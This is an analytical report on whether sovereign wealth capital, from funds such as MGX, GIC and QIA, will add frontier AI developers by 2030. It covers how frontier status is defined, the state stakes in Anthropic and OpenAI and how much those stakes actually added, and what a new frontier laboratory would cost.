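# Will sovereign wealth capital increase the number of frontier AI developers?

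## What the question means and who the frontier developers are now

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns, such as Qatar's QIA, Singapore's GIC or Saudi Arabia's PIF. Several such funds have put billions of dollars into artificial intelligence, and so have state-owned and state-backed companies. These companies include Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and MGX, an AI investment firm that the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 founded in 2024. "State capital" here means money from the funds and from these companies.

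Much sovereign wealth comes from places where nobody builds the most capable AI models, most of which come from companies in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still influences how others sell, use and regulate the models. Some of these jurisdictions are also capital-rich states, meaning they have a large investment fund and no frontier developer headquartered there. Such a state could found its own developer or back a young company abroad. It could also buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, which would make the largest developers larger without adding a new one.

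The amount a fund invests is not enough to tell which of these is happening. If a fund takes part of a funding round that other investors would gladly have filled, the company raises the same sum and the fund has changed very little. Economists call the difference an investment makes, compared with what would have happened without it, its additionality. A small investment that nobody else would have made can have much more additionality than a ten-billion-dollar investment that others would have replaced.

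### Three tests for a frontier developer

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models among the most capable in the world. This definition needs a cut-off, and there are at least three ways to set one: by rank, by the computing power used in training, and by time behind the leader.

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, defines a developer as having a frontier model once it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A developer that releases nothing can still qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is in that class. This provision is needed because some well-funded start-ups, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not plan to release models for now.

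The index in question is usually the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it, combines nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Knowledge work rests mainly on simulated business projects, in which the model reads through source files and produces documents for grading.
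- Coding covers changes to open-source software and tasks in a computer terminal.
- Science covers research tasks in a terminal and hard physics problems.
- The general category has 3,000 factual questions, on which a model loses marks for making up answers, and another 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge.

Most of the evaluations produce a percentage, but the business projects produce an Elo rating, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 earns half the available marks.

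Two features of the index matter for state-funded models. First, it consists mostly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately, so a government could fund an excellent Arabic model and see little of that quality in the score. Second, Artificial Analysis brings in harder tests when models master the old ones, which lowers scores even though the models have not changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first published a result on 1 September, but it scores 50 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses version 5.0. An earlier revision lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. For this reason, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) keeps scores from different versions in separate fields in *AA Intelligence Index*.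 Small patches within a version seem to matter much less. Mistral's best model scored 26 on both 5.0 and 5.0.2.

The compute test comes from California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers first set the revenue threshold at $100 million but raised it in response to objections, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. A state-funded laboratory with no sales and no large affiliates could therefore cross the compute threshold without facing the heaviest duties.

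A compute threshold is useful because a developer can cross it without displacing another, but it stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has 61 by 2030. These are counts of models, not developers, but they indicate that the number of developers above the threshold will also rise.

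The line of 10²⁶ operations is already low relative to what a frontier developer spends on computing. By a rough calculation, one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform that many operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about seventy times as much.

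The third test asks how long ago the leading developer first had a model as good as this developer's best one. Revisions to the index don't affect the comparison if both models have scores on the same version. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and scores 50 on version 5.0, so any developer whose best model scored below 50 in early December 2026 was more than three months behind, or close to it given rounding and test noise. The best model from the Chinese developer Moonshot scores 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which puts Moonshot just past the three-month mark. The lag depends on the skill being tested. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind. That model was GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

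### The field in December 2026

The table applies all three tests. Its scores come from version 5.0 of the index and its patches. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and its pages on *Kimi*, *SpaceXAI*, *DeepSeek*, *Mistral* and *Cohere* give those developers' scores. Anthropic's score comes from "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)", Google's third place from "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon", and Meta's score from "Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...", all published by Artificial Analysis in November 2026. The ranks compare only the developers listed.

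| Developer | Best-scoring model | Rank among developers | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 1 | Almost certainly | 0 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra: between 46 and 65 | 2 | Almost certainly | Under 3 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Neon: between 46 and 65 | 3 | Almost certainly | Under 3 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 4 | Uncertain | A little over 3 |
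| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder: 44 | 5 | Almost certainly | A little over 3 |
| SpaceX, which now owns xAI (US) | Grok 4.7: 35 | 6 | Yes | About 5, perhaps more |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 32 | 7 | Uncertain | Around 6 or more |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4: 26 | 8 | No, as of July 2026 | Over 6 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Command A+: 6 | 9 | No, as of July 2026 | Well over 6 |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. Schwab and colleagues applied the California threshold to published estimates of training compute as of 30 July 2026, and they treat Mistral and Cohere as boundary cases that fall below it. The large American companies spend enough that we can infer they meet the threshold. Moonshot and DeepSeek are less certain, because a developer that trains efficiently can reach a high score with less computation.

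The lags in the lower half of the table are estimates, and SpaceX's is the hardest to estimate. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored essentially even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Artificial Analysis had already ranked GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, so on this evidence SpaceX had matched a leading model from July, which is now nearly five months old. But Grok 4.7 has done poorly on the harder tests of version 5.0, so the real gap may be wider.

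The tests produce different lists of frontier developers. A top-five rule gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Meta, though Z.ai, which is not in the table, could belong in fifth place. The compute rule adds SpaceX but may exclude Moonshot, so it gives five American companies and an unknown number of Chinese ones. A limit of six months behind the leader gives six developers, the top five and SpaceX, with DeepSeek and Z.ai close to the cutoff. No developer in a capital-rich state passes any of the tests, and neither does Mistral, the strongest candidate in the table from outside the United States and China.

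Ranks are also very unstable. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model stood tenth on the index and that its flagship had missed a June release date. A day later Artificial Analysis listed the leading developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By late November Google was third and SpaceX had dropped out of the top five, although nobody had entered or left the industry in those three months. An entrant that reached fifth place for a single week in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that the number of frontier developers had grown.

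The number of frontier developers had already grown before any capital-rich state produced one. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two labs led Artificial Analysis's index, but in July 2026 six had a model scoring above 50 on the version then in use. The four that had caught up were SpaceX, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai, all American or Chinese. A rise in the number of developers is therefore poor evidence on its own that sovereign wealth funds caused it.

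### Four things state money can do

State capital can fund a new developer that reaches the frontier. It can also keep a trailing developer competing when it would otherwise have given up or fallen too far behind. It can make an existing leader bigger by paying for more chips and staff. And it can reduce the number of developers, for instance when a leader uses a fund's money to buy a rival, hire away its researchers or outbid it for computing power.

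Sovereign wealth capital can raise the number of frontier developers only by helping new ones enter or existing ones survive. Helping an existing leader grow doesn't change the number at first, but may lower it later. If extra money makes the leader improve faster, a rival that improves at its old pace falls further behind each year, and eventually lags by more than any fixed time limit for counting as a frontier developer.

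State capital can raise the number of frontier developers by keeping one in business, an effect that is easy to overlook when the total is falling. Suppose there are six frontier developers today and that without state capital there would be four at the end of 2030. If a fund rescues one of the two that would have dropped out, there will be five, which is fewer than today but one more than there would have been without the fund. Conversely, the count could rise from six to eight with sovereign wealth funds owning shares in both newcomers, but the funds would have added no developers if private investors had been ready to finance the same companies.

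The events of 2026 suggest that the survival of existing developers deserves as much attention as the entry of new ones. Meta and SpaceX spent a long time in the second tier before they came back, and Google's recovery took about three months. All three could draw on a large company's resources while they were behind. An independent developer can't, so it depends on investors who will wait. A state fund with a horizon of decades could plausibly be such an investor, if it wants to own a company in trouble.

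### The test for the end of 2030

Time behind the leader is a better test of who counts as a frontier developer than a top-five rule or the California threshold. A top-five rule can show whether a particular newcomer has arrived, but it will still count five developers in 2030, however much anyone invests. The California threshold is fixed, so more developers will pass it as computing gets cheaper, even if the gap between the leaders and the rest doubles.

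A developer will therefore count as a frontier developer on 31 December 2030 if its best model performs at least as well as the best model publicly released by 30 June 2030. Both models must have scores on the same version of the Intelligence Index, or on a successor of similar breadth. FutureSearch's clause for unreleased models also applies, so a laboratory that keeps its best model private can qualify on the basis of credible reporting and expert assessment. The developer must have trained the model itself, so a national programme that adapts someone else's model does not qualify. Two laboratories under one owner count as one developer.

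The starting figure is six, though it could reasonably be five or eight depending on how one judges SpaceX, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also depends on the six-month limit. With a three-month limit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would qualify today, and Moonshot would narrowly miss. A twelve-month limit would add more Chinese developers and perhaps Mistral. Six months is long enough that one delayed release does not remove a company like Google, and short enough that a qualifying model is still close to the best available.

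## How state funds buy into Anthropic and OpenAI

The simplest way for a capital-rich state to invest in frontier AI is to buy shares in a company that already builds it. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked developers. The effect of these purchases depends on how much the funds invested and whether others would have invested the same amount.

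Start-ups sell new shares in funding rounds, usually labeled in alphabetical order. A lead investor typically negotiates the price and terms, and co-leads are other prominent investors in the round. The table's valuations for private rounds are "post-money", meaning they include the new cash.

Most of the details come from the companies, which published the terms of Anthropic's Series F (Anthropic and GIC, 2025), Series G (Anthropic, 2026) and Series H (Anthropic, 2026), and of OpenAI's own round (OpenAI, 2026). *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports the final proceeds of Anthropic's stock-market listing. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the valuation, and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) covers MGX's part in the listing.

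| Date | Deal | Money raised | Valuation | State investors and their role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC and QIA took part |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC led with the investment firm Coatue; MGX co-led; QIA and Temasek took part |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX co-led; Temasek took part |
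| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC co-led; MGX and Temasek took part, and reportedly QIA |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, stock-market listing | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | MGX bought more shares |

Temasek is Singapore's other large state investor, alongside GIC. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part in the Series H, but its role is less certain than the rest because Anthropic did not list it among the significant investors.

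The funds explain these purchases in commercial terms. GIC (2026) described its Series G investment as part of a "lifecycle" approach, in which it keeps buying into a company as the company grows, and its head of private equity called Anthropic the clear leader in AI for businesses. MGX's board cited "deep conviction" in OpenAI's growth, according to a UAE state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24 (*Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026*, 2026). The $122 billion round was the fifth time MGX had added to its OpenAI stake. One of the earlier purchases came in the round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025).

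### MGX and its outside investors

MGX appears in more of these deals than any other Gulf investor. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, when ChatGPT's success persuaded the emirate that it needed a dedicated AI investment vehicle, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's National Security Adviser.

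In July 2026 MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, above its $45 billion target. The money came from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The fund had already invested in 14 companies. Bloomberg reported that MGX's wider target was more than $100 billion in assets. MGX also owns stakes in the data-centre company Aligned, the software company Databricks, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and xAI and its parent SpaceX.

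Managing money for outside investors probably makes MGX less likely to found a developer at home. A firm that invests only its own government's money can accept a loss in exchange for local skills or prestige if the government wants that, but MGX also owes a return to its North American and Asian institutional clients. It would struggle to justify putting their money into a new Gulf laboratory that starts far behind when it could buy shares in Anthropic instead. MGX presented Fund I as a way for investors to gain exposure to AI across chips, infrastructure and software, which is a different purpose from building up one national company.

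The constraint is only partial. Fund I accounts for only about half of the $100 billion target, so MGX may have a good deal of Abu Dhabi's own money to invest on other terms. Its chair is also responsible for national security and may have aims besides profit. But nearly everything MGX has bought so far would make sense for a purely commercial investor who was optimistic about AI.

### Round size and the state's own cheque

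Headlines tend to name a funding round's lead investors alongside its total size, which can make a state fund's contribution look many times larger than it was. The funds rarely disclose how much they invested, but other figures sometimes show the most they could have invested.

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's $122 billion round, and Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That left $12 billion for everyone else. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks, so if the $122 billion includes that money, at most about $9 billion came from MGX, Temasek, Microsoft and the 22 other investors that OpenAI named. In that case MGX, which "co-led a $122 billion round", supplied at most about 7 percent of the money. If the 25 investors had split the $9 billion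 equally, each would have invested $360 million.

OpenAI received less cash at the time than the round's total, because $35 billion of Amazon's commitment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

Two days before Anthropic announced its Series G, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". If the final amount was between $300 million and $900 million, MGX supplied 1 to 3 percent of a round that it co-led. GIC, one of the two leads, presumably paid more, but it has described its investments only as "significant".

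### How much of Anthropic does MGX own?

Anthropic's listing allows an estimate of the value of MGX's stake. Varghese reported that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17. An unrealised gain is the current value of the shares minus what the owner paid for them, so the stake was worth about $20 billion more than MGX paid for it.

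Dina reported a value of $1.6 trillion for Anthropic on 20 November, when the shares closed at $88.91, which implies about 18 billion shares. This count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, so MGX's stake of at least $20 billion was at least 1.1 percent of the company.

Calculating an upper limit requires an assumption about what MGX paid. Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares in its listing and the accompanying private sale. Subtracting these leaves 16.6 billion shares, which puts the Series H price at about $58 a share. The same method gives about $25 for the Series G. These prices are approximate because they ignore any other changes in the number of shares.

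| Average price MGX paid | Shares held | Total cost | Value at $97.17 | Share of Anthropic, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the lower limit) | 206 million | $0 | $20 billion | 1.1% |
| $25, the Series G price | 277 million | $7 billion | $27 billion | 1.5% |
| $58, the Series H price | 511 million | $30 billion | $50 billion | 2.8% |

The bottom row is very unlikely. The Series H raised $65 billion, including $15 billion from large cloud companies, and MGX neither led nor co-led the round, so it can hardly have supplied $30 billion. MGX also told Bloomberg that buying across several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive. A stake of 1 to 2 percent, bought for less than $10 billion, fits the evidence best. If we count only the 13.3 billion existing shares, the stakes in the table range from 1.5 percent in the top row to 3.8 percent in the bottom row.

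The gain also suggests that MGX bought many of its shares early. Even $1 billion invested at the Series G price would have gained only about $3 billion. Most of the other $17 billion must come from a much larger investment than Bloomberg reported or from shares that MGX bought at lower prices before February 2026. EnterpriseAM described QIA as the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before the Series G. But Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX's board called its Series G purchase a "follow-on" investment, so MGX already had a stake. If MGX bought those earlier shares from existing shareholders, none of that money went to Anthropic.

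MGX's stake is comparable in size to those of Anthropic's main venture-capital backers. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price of $83. Amazon and Google own far more, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the existing shares.

### What a stake buys

A state fund that buys into Anthropic gets a share of the profits but very little control. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company, but their shares carry no vote, according to the prospectus that Lichtenberg describes. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). On those matters, they can outvote all other shareholders combined, including MGX, GIC and QIA. A separate trust elects a majority of the board.

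Stakes of 1 or 2 percent are also much smaller than those that used to come with a board seat. The venture firm Accel owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when the company went public, and Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber. Each firm had a partner on the board of the company it invested in.

Amazon and Google's influence over Anthropic comes from their other dealings with the company. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, and about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these providers might put their own computing needs first and can see some of its prices. A fund that supplies only money has no comparable influence, though a state that also supplied data centres or electricity on a large scale might.

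Shareholding gave the funds some early information. At MGX's October board meeting, directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI while both were still private. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, so its shareholders have lost most of that advantage. There is no sign that the stakes give the funds access to the technology, so even a long-held stake may not bring a fund closer to training a frontier model at home. None of the funding announcements mentions a transfer of model weights, a research laboratory in an investor's country or training for its engineers.

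Goodwill in Washington is harder to assess. According to the promotional site UAE Perspectives, MGX aims to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio into projects in the United States, including OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme. It also took a stake in the joint venture that kept TikTok running in America. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies when Anthropic's shares began trading. It's reasonable to suppose that Abu Dhabi hopes for political credit for this spending. But the evidence is circumstantial, and any credit would depend on all of MGX's American investments, not only its Anthropic stake.

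### From refusing Gulf money to accepting it

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited national security. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic originally refused the region's money on both security and moral grounds.

Anthropic's policy changed in July 2025, when Amodei told employees in a leaked internal message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive, The American Bazaar reported, but acknowledged reservations. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," Amodei wrote, adding that it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". QIA took part in the Series F about six weeks later, and MGX co-led the Series G the following February.

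Critics saw this as a company giving up a principle when it became expensive to keep. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the message as evidence that AI companies known for their ethics abandon their standards as they compete for funds. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, was more sympathetic, calling the dilemma troubling but potentially unavoidable.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, with China as its main example. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the policy paper left out Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of Anthropic, and accused the company of a double standard on authoritarian rule.

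The voting rules address part of this criticism, because a small stake with little or no voting power gives an authoritarian government no obvious way to direct Anthropic's research or obtain its models. But the government still profits, as Amodei conceded, and a company that expects to ask the same investors for money again still faces informal pressure. That pressure was probably strongest while Anthropic was private and raising a larger sum every few months. It should be weaker now that the company can sell shares to the public.

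Amodei's argument also contains a claim about additionality. Accepting the money was necessary only if Anthropic could not have raised enough elsewhere.

### Would private investors have filled the gap?

Other investors would almost certainly have bought the shares that MGX bought in the listing. Orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg story that Gulf News listed alongside Varghese's article. That is about $570 billion of orders for an initial offering of $81.3 billion. True demand was lower, because investors in a popular offering often ask for more shares than they want, expecting to receive only a fraction. But even if only a quarter of the orders were genuine, they would have come to more than $140 billion. Many hedge funds that missed out paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, 34 percent above the offer price.

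The private rounds had no public order book, but they also attracted more money than the companies first sought or expected. Bloomberg reported Anthropic's Series G at "more than $20 billion" two days before it closed at $30 billion. OpenAI originally sought $110 billion, according to Verdict, and Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together committed exactly that amount. OpenAI could therefore have met its target without MGX, Temasek or any other financial investor, although $35 billion of Amazon's commitment was conditional and might never have arrived.

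The best argument on the other side is that very few investors can provide this much money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI came to need more than many venture-capital firms could supply. In 2024 Menlo Ventures had to pool money from many small investors in a special vehicle to put $750 million into Anthropic. More than 20 firms had rejected Anthropic's early pitch, and its first backers came largely from the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Given this history, Anthropic had reason to worry in mid-2025 about relying on private money alone.

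That worry looks much less justified after 2025. Private firms led the Series F, and four more led the Series H, which was five times as large. By the time it listed, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from about 230. Fund managers such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Capital Group, which manage far more money than a typical venture firm, had joined the rounds. Chipmakers and cloud companies had also invested, which gains them a customer as well as a shareholding.

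By a rough calculation, state funds added between $1 billion and $3 billion to what Anthropic would otherwise have raised in its Series F, G and H. This assumes that they supplied 10 to 15 percent of the $108 billion total, and that other investors would have replaced 80 to 90 percent of their money. State funds made up about 11 percent of the investors that Anthropic named as leads, co-leads or significant investors in the Series G (4 of 37) and the Series H (3 of 28). The extra money would cover between ten days and a month of Anthropic's recent spending on computing, which Epoch AI puts at almost $10 billion a quarter. Both assumptions are guesses, but the contribution stays modest unless private investors were far less willing to invest than they appeared.

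This could be too low for two reasons. State funds also invest through venture and private-equity firms, so some of the money counted as private in these rounds probably came from states. Strong demand also raises the share price even when it doesn't change the amount raised, so a company can sell a smaller stake for the same cash and has more room to raise money later.

Whether state money adds to what a company could raise elsewhere also depends on the market. Anthropic sold its shares while investors were very eager, but the Nasdaq fell 10 percent that same week, its worst week since the start of the Covid pandemic. OpenAI is still private and may not list until 2027. If private investors became unwilling to fund a company that still needed tens of billions of dollars, its survival could depend on state money.

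## What a new frontier developer costs and which states could pay

A state that wants its own frontier developer has to pay for computers, researchers and several years of losses. The cost depends mostly on whether the developer needs to reach the frontier only once or stay there while the leaders keep spending more.

### The parts of the bill

The final training run is a small part of the cost. Before that run, researchers test methods on smaller models, and many of these trials fail. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other labs show the same pattern.

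Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's projected 2025 spending at about $9.7 billion and its projected revenue at $4.5 billion. Computing for research and training accounts for $4.1 billion of the spending, and running the models for customers accounts for another $2.7 billion. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

Most of the money for computing goes into data centres, whose size the industry measures in gigawatts of electric power. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a yearly figure is often more useful. Epoch AI puts the full cost, including the return investors expect, at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing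 equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Anthropic's recent borrowing is a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for slightly more than one gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Per gigawatt, the chips and buildings together come to about $45 billion, close to the $44 billion that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* gives as typical. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that typical figure.

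Researchers are expensive too, especially for a newcomer. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay partly in shares that employees expect to rise in value, while a state-backed laboratory would probably have to pay in cash. It would also have to compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving.

The cost of a new developer also includes its operating losses. Anthropic started in 2021 and still had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the last quarter of that year, it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That recovery was very fast, but it came about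 five years after the company started, and Anthropic's models were among the best available. A newcomer with a weaker model could take much longer to recover.

### The leaders' spending keeps growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about ninety times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs are quadrupling each year and OpenAI's are tripling.

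The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres has grown similarly, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

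Customers now pay for much of this. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Anthropic has also signed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel contracts making up 70 percent of that value. Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether it uses it or not, which gives states reason to doubt that the leaders will soon slow down.

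Growth at the recent rate can't continue until 2030, though. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI argues that the two leaders can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its computing power. After that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The large cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, which seems a better guide to the rest of the decade than threefold or fourfold growth.

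### One gigawatt compared with keeping pace

Suppose a state funds a developer with one gigawatt of computing power from 2027 to 2030. At current chip efficiency, that would power 500,000 to 600,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is roughly equal to two and a half of the older H100s, so the developer would have the equivalent of about 1.25 to 1.5 million H100s. That is slightly more than the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's other costs that year are a reasonable guide to the new developer's.

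| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year | $34 billion |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion a year, as at Anthropic in 2025 | $12 billion |
| Total | | $46 billion |

Buying the data centre outright would raise the total to about $53 billion, though the state would own the buildings and some ageing chips at the end. Either way, the total cost is around $50 billion, or a little over $12 billion a year.

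This sum would buy a serious laboratory. SpaceX's AI division had the computing power of only about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and, after a large expansion, matched one of the leading models the following summer. But a gigawatt is a shrinking fraction of the leaders' capacity. It is only a fifth or a sixth of the capacity forecast for each of them this month, and would be about a twelfth of OpenAI's if it reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

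To keep pace, a developer also has to match the growth in spending. The next table starts from the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on computing in 2026 and adds up spending over the following four years at different growth rates. The last column halves the total, because about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, and a newcomer would have few.

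| Yearly growth in a leader's spending | Leader's total, 2027–2030 | Research and training half |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 50 percent | $610 billion | $305 billion |
| 70 percent | $890 billion | $445 billion |
| 100 percent | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion |
| 200 percent, OpenAI's recent rate | $6 trillion | $3 trillion |

With 70 percent growth and $65 billion for staff (an estimate explained below), keeping pace would cost about $510 billion. That is roughly ten times the cost of the one-gigawatt developer, and computing accounts for nearly all of the difference. The leader would spend more than $400 billion in 2030 alone.

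A developer can be six months behind the leader and still count as a frontier developer, which lowers the cost somewhat. If the leader's spending grows by 70 percent a year, it was about 23 percent lower six months ago than it is today. A developer that followed the same path six months late would pay about $340 billion for computing instead of $445 billion, and its total bill would still be around $400 billion.

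### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Using a different method, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches a similar figure in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). He estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier developer together. He wrote the essay in June 2026, just after a US government order had led Anthropic to withdraw its leading model worldwide. He wanted both to give governments serious about independence a plan and to show why they probably won't attempt it.

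| Part of the project | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in data centres totalling 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies in the member countries | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
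| Access to American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Sum of the parts | $486–511 billion |

Leicht says his computing numbers might be "off by a lot" and claims only that they have the right order of magnitude. But his price per gigawatt is reasonable. It is $46–60 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $38–44 billion, and he added a premium because the project would be inexperienced and would have to buy in a tight market.

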